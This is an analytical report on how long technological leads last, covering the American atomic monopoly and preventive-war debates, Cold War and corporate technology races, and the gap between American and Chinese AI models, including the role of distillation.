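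The committee did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender. It thought the bombing would unite most of the population against the United States and would not seriously hinder an initial Soviet advance into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though shortages, especially of fuel, would weaken Soviet forces later. The Soviet Union had recently won a war in which it lost about 27 million people, ten times the number the committee expected the bombs to kill.

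The committee still wanted the bombs used early, because it considered them the only way to do rapid and serious damage to Soviet war-making capacity and thought they would greatly reduce Allied casualties. The United States would still have had to fight a long war, though the bombs would have been very valuable in it.

### The Baruch Plan

The American government also tried to trade its lead for a system of international control. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had proposed telling Soviet leaders about the bomb before anyone used it, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. Ord writes that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt, but that Churchill rejected the idea outright. Ord thinks there was little to lose, since Soviet spies already had access to the technology, though he is unsure how much the proposal would have helped.

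In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect all countries for secret work. Once the system was operating, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch added that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations.

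Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and discuss inspection afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

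The dispute over timing was hard to settle because each side's plan put the larger risk on the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have had the experience to rebuild them faster than anyone else if the agreement collapsed. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

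A more generous offer might have failed too. Stalin's crash programme was ten months old when Baruch spoke, and Stalin had no intention of accepting permanent inferiority or letting foreign inspectors into his country. Truman told Baruch not to give up the American weapons until he was sure nobody else could arm. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

### The case for preventive war

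Some people in the West thought the United States should use or threaten force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it would not accept international control of atomic weapons. He hoped Stalin would give way, but accepted that he might not. In 1948, newspapers reported that Russell had called for an immediate attack, which he denied. He later denied ever having supported preventive war, then acknowledged in a 1959 BBC interview that he had favoured the threat and had been prepared for the West to carry it out.

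The mathematician John von Neumann went further and favoured preventive war, according to *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary. It quotes him as asking why the United States should wait until tomorrow to bomb the Soviet Union when it could do so today. The quotation is second-hand, and the magazine dates it to 1950, after the monopoly had ended. Also in 1950, Truman's Navy Secretary publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for talking about attacking Soviet atomic sites.

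The argument depends on how likely a later war was and whether an early one would prevent it. Let *N* be the deaths from attacking now, *L* the deaths from a later nuclear war, *p* the chance of that war if nobody attacks, and *q* the chance that attacking now would prevent it. Counting only deaths, attacking now is better if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *N*

Suppose an early war would kill 10 million people and a later one 100 million. If the early war were certain to prevent the later one, it would save lives on average whenever the chance of a later war was above 10 per cent. If the early war had only a one-in-four chance of preventing the later one, that threshold would rise to 40 per cent. Von Neumann thought war with the Soviet Union was inevitable, which puts the chance of a later war close to 100 per cent. But the chance that an early war would prevent it matters just as much, and Harmon and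 colleagues gave little reason to think that chance was high. A damaged but undefeated Soviet Union could have occupied Western Europe and gone on building a bomb at sites the Americans had not found.

The government rejected preventive war on moral and practical grounds. NSC 68, a secret policy review sent to Truman in April 1950, argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender. In September, Truman said publicly that such wars were the weapon of dictators. The intelligence forecasts may have mattered too, since officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had little reason to consider a preventive attack in 1948.

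### How long did American superiority last?

After 1949, the Soviet Union could build atomic bombs, but it had far fewer of them than the United States did. These estimates come from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, published by an Indian disarmament coalition:

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 235 | 1 | 235 to 1 |
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 74 to 1 |
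| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 15 to 1 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 13 to 1 |
| 1965 | 31,982 | 6,129 | 5 to 1 |

The ratio of American to Soviet stockpiles fell quickly, but the Soviet lag in years grew. The Soviet Union was four years behind with its first bomb. Its 1955 stockpile was roughly the size of the American one six years earlier, and its 1965 stockpile was about eight years behind. By most estimates, the Soviet total did not overtake the American one until the late 1970s, almost thirty years after the monopoly ended. One reason is that American production grew enormously after 1949, partly in response to the Soviet test and the Korean War.

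The United States was probably closest to having a decisive advantage in the early 1950s, after it had lost its monopoly. In 1951, its stockpile passed the 400 bombs that planners had wanted. Burr writes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of that year and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. By then, the American stockpile had reached 1,169 weapons by the official count. President Eisenhower privately asked in 1953 whether the country might have a duty to start a war before the Soviet threat became too great, but his government formally rejected preventive war the following year. The United States could have done far more damage than in 1948, but the Soviet Union could now hit American allies with atomic bombs, and perhaps some American cities.

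If the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in mid-1953, as the CIA thought most likely, the United States might by then have had hundreds of atomic bombs, and perhaps a hydrogen bomb, while the Soviet Union had none. That would have been a far stronger position than the one it had in 1949. But the United States might have built fewer bombs without a Soviet test to alarm it.

Norris argues in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical advance, and that the United States could neither sustain its superiority nor take advantage of it. This is convincing if taking advantage means forcing the Soviet Union to give up territory or weapons. The monopoly did not stop Stalin from tightening his control of Eastern Europe, or from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. But he didn't shoot down the aircraft that supplied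 the city, and fear of American bombs may have been one reason.

There is some evidence that the monopoly had restrained Stalin. Burr says that having a bomb emboldened him to support North Korea's plan to invade the South, and quotes a historian who found him more confident of the communist bloc's strength. If so, the monopoly helped discourage some attacks, and the numerical superiority that followed was less effective at doing so. When North Korea invaded in June 1950, the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union about five.

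## What do other technology races show about how long leads last?

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted just over four years, one of the longer leads of the Cold War. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important, with the approximate gap between the first and second countries to get each one. The median gap was 20 months. The gap was 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

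Leads used to last much longer. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans mastered porcelain over a thousand years after the Chinese did. Bostrom thinks the gaps have narrowed because knowledge now spreads around the world faster. Stealth aircraft, which are not on his list, are an exception. The United States had them in service more than thirty years before any other country did.

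The table gives more exact dates for the four non-nuclear technologies on Bostrom's list, and adds battleships, the Moon landing and stealth.

| Technology | First | Next to build its own | Lag | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months | Germany already made warships, guns and armour |
| Intercontinental missile, full-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months | The Soviet Union gave very large rockets priority earlier |
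| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, September 1959 | Soviet Union, January 1960 | 4 months | The first Soviet missile was hard to deploy |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | Both programmes were already under way |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 23 days | Both programmes were already under way |
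| People on the Moon | United States, July 1969 | Nobody yet | 57 years so far | The Soviet Union gave up |
| Multiple-warhead missile in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years | The United States was ahead in small computers and warheads |
| Stealth aircraft in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | About 34 years | Know-how was hard to copy, and rivals started late |

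Bostrom's dates are right for the milestones he chose, but other milestones give different lead times. He dates intercontinental missiles from their deployment, which puts the United States four months ahead. The Soviet Union had flown one over its full range fifteen months before the United States did. But its R-7 missile took many hours to prepare for launch and needed enormous launch pads, so the Soviet Union deployed only a handful, even as American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in its favour. In human spaceflight, Bostrom's one-month gap is between Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth and Alan Shepard's fifteen-minute flight, which did not reach orbit. The first American orbit came ten months after Gagarin's.

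The lags in space were short because the United States and the Soviet Union each started work before the other had succeeded. Both had announced satellite plans in 1955. In September 1956, the US Army launched a rocket that could probably have put a small satellite into orbit if it had carried a live final stage. But the government had given the job to a Navy project, whose first attempt exploded on the launch pad two months after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite. The Army then launched a satellite within eight weeks. The United States might well have been first if the government had chosen the Army's project.

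Other countries took far longer. By Bostrom's dates, France became the third country to launch a satellite in 1965, eight years after the first, and China became the third to launch a person in 2003, 42 years after the first. The gap between the first two countries is therefore a poor guide to how soon a technology will spread. That gap matters most when one rival is much stronger than the rest, as the Soviet Union was.

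The American lead in multiple-warhead missiles lasted longer, but it did the United States little good. The 1972 agreement limiting the superpowers' missile launchers set no limit on warheads, partly because the United States didn't want to give up a technology in which it led. But Soviet missiles were bigger, and the largest eventually carried ten warheads, compared with three on the main American land-based missile. American planners began to worry that a Soviet first strike could destroy their missiles in the ground. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences a few years earlier.

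### How did Britain stay ahead in battleships?

HMS *Dreadnought* carried ten 12-inch guns, whereas earlier battleships usually had four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones. It also had steam turbines, which made it faster. The ship made all existing battleships look obsolete, including those of the Royal Navy, which had the most to lose.

The Royal Navy built *Dreadnought* in little more than a year and concealed many of the details, but the idea was already public. An Italian designer had published a similar design in 1903, and the United States and Japan were both planning such ships before Britain began building its own. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) reports that the German navy had known about the idea since 1903. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy's building programme, had resisted it because more expensive ships might lose him political support. Germany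 laid down its first ship of this kind in July 1907, seven months after *Dreadnought* entered service.

The first German ships still had piston engines. Germany's first large warship with turbines followed in 1910, and by 1911 even firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines. German rangefinders, which had been well behind British ones, became at least as good. At Jutland in 1916, the main naval battle of the First World War, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German ones hit their targets. Gilli and Gilli conclude that the two fleets were roughly equal in technology, and that Germany had needed only three to five years to copy a ship that drew on five decades of British experience.

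Britain kept its lead in numbers by building more ships. In 1909, after a public scare about German construction, the government agreed to order eight large warships instead of the four it had planned. By August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts, counting the faster and more lightly armoured battlecruisers, and Germany had 17. At Jutland in 1916, Britain had 37 and Germany had 21. Britain's advantage was about 1.7 to 1 at the start of the war and slightly more at Jutland, long after Germany had caught up in design.

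Money and priorities explain this better than the date of the first ship does. Britain depended on its navy and had the world's largest shipbuilding industry. Germany also had to prepare for a land war against France and Russia, and it cut naval budgets as that war became more likely. The result fits the earlier model of nanofactories, in which the final ratio depends on resources and efficiency, not starting dates. If Germany had outspent Britain, being first with *Dreadnought* would probably have given the Royal Navy a lead of no more than a few years.

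### Why did nobody follow the Americans to the Moon?

In April 1961, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised the American government that it had an excellent chance of beating the Soviet Union to a Moon landing. A landing, he reasoned, would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had. Both countries would have to build one almost from scratch, so the Soviet lead in existing rockets would count for much less. President Kennedy announced the goal the following month.

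The Soviet leadership did not approve a Moon landing programme until August 1964. Its leading rocket designers quarrelled over fuels and engines, and the programme had much less money than Apollo, which cost about $25 billion at the time. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, had a first stage with thirty engines, which its builders never tested as a whole on the ground. All four launches failed between February 1969 and November 1972. The Soviet Union stopped work on the N1 in 1974, concentrated on space stations, and denied for years that it had been in the race.

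By then, the Soviet Union had little reason to continue. The prize was prestige, and nearly all of it went to the first country to land, as in a patent race. A second Moon landing would not have protected the Soviet Union, whereas being the second country to build an atomic bomb had. Soviet robots had also brought back some lunar soil, at far lower cost.

The 57 years are also a misleading measure of American capability. After the last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972, the United States stopped making the rocket that had carried them and lost the ability to land people there. A leader that stops making something can end up partly in the position of a latecomer, and this happens in smaller programmes too. Gilli and Gilli describe how the United States tried to remake a secret material for nuclear warheads that it had produced in the 1980s. There were few records, and almost everyone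 who knew the process had left or retired. It took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed.

### Why was stealth so hard to copy?

A stealth aircraft's shape and materials reduce the radar energy it reflects back to an enemy. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published some of the mathematics behind this in 1962. The US Air Force translated his work in 1971, and an engineer at Lockheed used it to predict how much radar energy different shapes would reflect. Lockheed's F-117 entered service in 1983. The Soviet Union had the theory first, and anyone could read it, but only the United States used it to build a stealth aircraft in the twentieth century.

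Gilli and Gilli attribute this to the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. A machine with 300 parts has about 45,000 possible pairs of parts, while one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. In most pairs, the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do. Software adds to the complexity. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-22 had 1.7 million.

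An imitator therefore needs laboratories, test ranges, machine tools and experienced staff before using a stolen design. The Soviet Union learned from spies how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Stealth aircraft need similar care in manufacturing, because three screws standing up from the surface by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil an aircraft's ability to avoid radar. Much of the knowledge is also tacit and spread among many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a later stealth fighter, so a spy or defector could reveal only a fraction of what the organisation knew.

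Gilli and Gilli chose China as a hard test of this argument because it had advantages that Germany had lacked. Its economy had grown enormously, it had ready access to foreign technology, and its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth fighters. It also obtained the wreckage of an F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999. China started work on the J-20 stealth fighter in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017. The American F-22, which entered service in 2005, had also taken about twenty years.

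Imitation therefore saved China almost no time, while Mansfield's commercial imitators needed about 70 per cent as long as the innovators. But China began with a much weaker aircraft industry, so copying may have saved several years that China then lost through inexperience. Copying may also have saved some money. The J-20 cost an estimated $100–120 million, 16 to 30 per cent less than the F-22's $143 million, though Gilli and Gilli put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent.

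Engines were among the worst problems. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, but the engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. Early J-20s had underpowered engines, and in 2019 Gilli and Gilli considered the aircraft clearly inferior to the F-22.

This evidence suggests that spillover may be greatest for a follower close enough to the leader to understand what it sees, whereas the earlier model assumed that a follower gains more from copying the further behind it is. Bostrom compares a follower to a racing cyclist who rides in the leader's slipstream but loses the shelter after falling too far back. A country without the right machine tools or test pilots may learn little from a very advanced rival, so a large lead could be easier to keep than a small one.

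Complexity explains only part of the 34-year lead. China did not start its programme until about fifteen years after the F-117 entered service, and the Soviet Union, which had the strongest reason to build a stealth aircraft, collapsed in 1991. The lead might have been much shorter if a well-funded Soviet programme had begun in the early 1980s.

The comparison with battleships has problems too. Robert Farley points out in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies. Germany may have copied it quickly for that reason, rather than because all weapons were easier to copy in 1906. He adds that many important weapons, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master than a stealth fighter. Andrea and Mauro Gilli reply in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the rise in complexity matters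 more than the type of innovation. They also argue that China was behind in engines and software as well as stealth, and that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. But *Dreadnought* and the stealth fighter differ in both period and type of innovation, so comparing these two cases can't show which matters more.

The gap has narrowed since 2019. China has fitted J-20s with better domestic engines. By most outside estimates, it has built more J-20s than the 187 F-22s the United States put into service, though the United States and its allies also fly more than a thousand F-35s. Much of the delay therefore seems to have been the time China needed to build up an industry. A country that has done this once should be able to copy the next aircraft faster.

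A rival can also reduce the value of a lead without matching the technology. The F-117 lost in Serbia was shot down with a type of Soviet missile that dated from the early 1960s. It was one loss in many hundreds of missions, and stealth remained useful, but the defenders shot the aircraft down without any stealth technology of their own.

### Why can an inventor lose to a better user?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs to adopt and how much an organisation has to change to use it. If an innovation is expensive but fits existing forces, rich countries can adopt it fairly quickly. If it is cheap but requires a different kind of organisation, newer and more flexible groups may adopt it before older and wealthier ones. If it is both expensive and disruptive, few rivals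 will adopt it, and the first mover can keep its advantage for a long time.

Aircraft carriers are among his examples of an innovation that needs both. A navy has to pay for the ships and aircraft, train pilots to land on a moving deck, and promote officers who think aircraft matter more than battleships. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but that year it also gave control of naval aircraft to the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not get full control back until 1939. By 1941, Japan and the United States had better carrier aircraft and more experience of using carriers in large groups. Britain had lost its lead in an invention it fully understood, partly because of how it organised its forces.

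Horowitz and the Gillis disagree about what makes a military innovation hard to adopt. Horowitz puts more weight on paying for it and reorganising around it, while the Gillis think building the machine is often harder. They quote him as an example of scholars who think specific military technologies are not hard to copy. Both could be right about different weapons. Germany copied battleships easily but struggled to afford enough of them, while China had plenty of money but could not make the engine.

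Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He asks which country most widely spread a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, whereas many historians have asked which country dominated the most important new industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and standardised manufacturing across many American industries, helped by a large supply of trained mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States trained more software engineers and used computers more widely.

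This kind of diffusion is slow. In 1899, seventeen years after Edison opened his first power station in New York, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. The figure passed 50 per cent only around 1919. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and machines to get the full benefit, and many waited until their old equipment wore out. When a technology takes decades to affect the economy, inventing it a year or two early matters very little.

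Ding's argument is based on three industrial revolutions and concerns economic growth over decades. A nanofactory would presumably also be a general-purpose technology, so a country with more engineers who could design products for it might gain more in the long run than the country that built the first one. But a government that only wanted weapons would not need to wait for the rest of its economy to adapt, so Ding's theory is a better guide to peaceful competition than to a crisis lasting a few months.

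### Do pioneering companies stay ahead?

Companies offer far more cases than superpowers do. Early studies seemed to show that being first was an advantage. William Robinson and Claes Fornell (1985) studied 371 established consumer-goods businesses and found that pioneers had an average market share of about 29 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent for early followers and 13 per cent for late entrants. However, managers decided whether to describe their own business as a pioneer, several firms in the same market could claim to be one, and the database did not include pioneers that had gone out of business.

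Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis tried to correct these faults in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993). They traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using accounts written at the time, and counted only the first firm to sell a product in a category as its pioneer. By this definition, 47 per cent of pioneers had failed. The average pioneer had a market share of 10 per cent, and pioneers still led in only 11 per cent of the categories.

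If failed pioneers count as having no market share, the survivors must have averaged about 19 per cent, so leaving out the failures would explain roughly half of the gap between 10 and 29 per cent. Much of the rest probably comes from looser definitions of a pioneer. Procter & Gamble's Pampers, for example, is often called the pioneer of disposable nappies, although it was launched in 1961 and Americans could buy a brand called Chux in the 1930s.

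Golder and Tellis found that firms that led a market early in its growth did much better than pioneers. These early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, only 8 per cent of them failed, and their average market share was 28 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours early leaders, because a firm had to be successful already to count as one, whereas pioneers were counted simply for being first. Still, firms could enter many years late and win. For example, Ampex began selling video recorders in 1956 at about $50,000 each, and Japanese companies spent roughly twenty years developing machines that households could afford.

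Leaders can lose their position when conditions change. Keun Lee and Franco Malerba (2017) studied how leadership passed from one country to another in industries such as memory chips, mobile phones, cameras and steel. *The evolving boundary of green technology* (Barbieri, Hötte and Persoon) summarises their argument that changes in technology, demand or institutions open windows of opportunity for latecomers. Latecomers often begin by imitating, then develop their own ability to innovate, and sometimes skip a generation of technology.

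An existing leader may respond slowly to a new technology because it has invested heavily in the old one. Motorola sold the first handheld mobile phone in 1983 and was strong in analogue phones. Nokia overtook it in 1998, after networks had become digital, and Samsung overtook Nokia in 2012, after customers had turned to smartphones. Each leader lost its position during a change of technology, when its experience with the previous generation was worth less. A latecomer still has to be ready for the change, and most of the dozens of other companies that made phones in the 1990s never led the market.

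Something similar has happened in ordinary nanotechnology, which includes new materials, coatings and drugs but not nanofactories. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025) found that the United States gained an early lead from laboratories open to outside researchers, but that this lead began to shrink in the early 2000s. China passed the United States in patents in 2010 and in scientific papers in 2013, and has since moved much further ahead in both. The National Academies blame the decline on ageing equipment and stagnant investment in the United States while other countries were spending more.

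Papers and patents are imperfect measures of what a country can make. Barbieri and colleagues found that two changes in how databases classified and covered green technology each raised the number of recorded patents by about 10 per cent. Many of the added patents came from Japan, China and South Korea. Common methods of selecting the most valuable patents excluded between 42 and 93 per cent of the total. If nanotechnology patents have similar problems, the year China took the lead is uncertain. The long decline in the American share is harder to attribute to flaws in the patent data, because it appears in papers as well.

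### How far can we trust these comparisons?

These races are not a random sample. Bostrom chose technologies that both superpowers wanted badly, so each had a strong reason to catch up, which would tend to make the lags short. The lags would be much longer for technologies that one country developed and others ignored. Battleships, the Moon and stealth are useful examples because they ended so differently, but examples chosen for their contrast can't show which outcome is most common.

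There are also very few cases. Even if Bostrom's six lags were independent draws from one distribution, the next would have a one-in-seven chance of being longer than all of them, and the same chance of being shorter. The true uncertainty is larger because the cases are not independent, as all six come from the rivalry between the same two countries. Three of them are close to being a single race, because the Soviet Union used versions of one rocket, the R-7, as its first intercontinental missile and to launch its first satellite and Gagarin.

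An average of completed lags is also biased because it leaves out leads that have not ended, such as the Moon landing. Historians may also be unaware of secret leads. British government cryptographers discovered two of the main ideas behind modern encryption in the early 1970s but kept them secret until 1997, so the American academics who published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978 appeared to have been first. Other secret discoveries may never have become public, particularly if the country that made them found no use for them.

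Studies of companies avoid some of these problems because they cover more cases and can include the failures. But a company has to stop when it runs out of money or customers, while a government can keep going. Companies can also rarely use a temporary lead to destroy their competitors' factories.

None of these technologies could copy itself. Each new battleship or satellite took about as much labour and material as the one before, so a short delay left the follower only a few units behind. Gagarin's 23-day lead gave the Soviet Union a few more weeks of prestige. The same lead in nanofactories that doubled every day would put the first mover ahead by about eight million to one. Such factories would reach the limits of their owner's resources in about a month, and every other lag in the table is longer than that.

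## How durable are leads in AI development?

AI companies release new models every few months and outside researchers soon test them, so anyone can follow the lags in AI while the race is under way. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 standard tests (benchmarks) into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No model since then has led for 100 days. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, each holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

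A company can stay ahead for much longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, until OpenAI released o1, which led for another 98. OpenAI was ahead for more than six months in total, but the index records this as two short leads. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is smaller than the margin of error. Ignoring those cases would moderately lengthen several leads.

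### How far behind are the followers?

All of these leading models came from the United States. Since 2023, Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Most of the leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. OpenAI and its American rival Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models. The lag between open-weight and closed models is therefore almost a second measure of the gap between China and the United States.

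To calculate that lag, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The method favours the open-weight model. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the comparisons. If it had to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months rather than four. The average difference in score was 8 points. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months.

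All three figures may be too low, because developers can tune their models to do well on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Part of that difference may arise because companies that host open-weight models for outside testers sometimes configure them badly, which lowers their scores.

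The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on a public test of graduate-level science, against 90.9 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but 41.7 per cent against 60.7 on an unpublished test that involves rewriting programs in another language. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding.

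The science result also shows why a gap in test scores can mislead. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap in October at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. When both sides score close to full marks, the gap must be small, even if one side is many months behind.

The most detailed public measurements concern hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares two Chinese models with older American ones. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a model released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one five months older.

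The institute also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been a leader in hacking even when new. The published range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. The simulated networks had no active defenders. The institute regards them as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used fewer of them.

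UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. But in April 2026 two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen, and it said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the next Chinese candidate to do so, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was still significantly below the newest leading models in July.

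A single test can suggest a smaller lead than several tests combined. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had beaten leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic at finding known security flaws, though it trailed both at exploiting them. Epoch AI combined several hacking tests and put the same model six to seven months behind, according to a summary in its *Open-weight models*. CAISI estimated an overall lag of about eight months for V4-Pro.

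| Follower | What the testers compared | Estimated lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model, since 2023 | Overall score | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model, January–May 2026 | Overall score | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Overall score | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall score | About 6 months | CAISI |
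| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

All these lags measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability, which is lead time as defined at the start of this report. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader recently did. If it improves two-thirds as fast, a follower that is six months behind by the first measure will need nine months to reach the leader's current level.

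### How do followers catch up?

Chinese companies stay this close with far less computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. IFP calculates that this advantage alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The observed lag is shorter, and IFP attributes most of the difference to distillation, which it thinks shortens the lag by about six and a half months.

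In the earlier formula for the cost of a head start, each doubling of the budget gains a fixed amount of time. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so if that is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. On that basis, the six and a half months that followers gain from distillation equal two doublings, or four times as many chips.

Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, defines distillation as prompting one model to produce outputs that can help train another. For example, a company that wants its model to fix software faults can send a rival's model thousands of broken programs, record the steps that model takes to repair them, and train its own model to imitate those steps. The company does this without seeing the rival's weights and pays only for the outputs.

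Some models gain more than others from training on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model, which scored 79.8 per cent on a hard mathematics test. The smaller model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) scored 72.6 per cent, while the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent.

Distillation requires a modest amount of data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax allegedly held 13 million of these, mostly about programming. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would give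 MiniMax between 130 and 325 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates about 100 billion, which would still be 25 times the amount needed to distil R1.

Access to so much data doesn't prove that the data made most of the difference. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a rival's outputs give a model a useful start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. Epoch AI points out that a model usually also has to learn from its own trial and error, and guesses that distillation makes up for part, but not all, of a tenfold shortage of computing power. IFP's estimate is similar, though both estimates depend on a handful of experiments.

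New defences may help to settle the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block customers who harvest it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If IFP is right and the defences hold, the Chinese lag should grow from about seven months towards 13. If the sceptics are right, it should hardly change. Anthropic expects attackers to get round the defences, and resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Hiding the reasoning also protects programming skills less, because customers can still see the code the model writes and the actions it takes.

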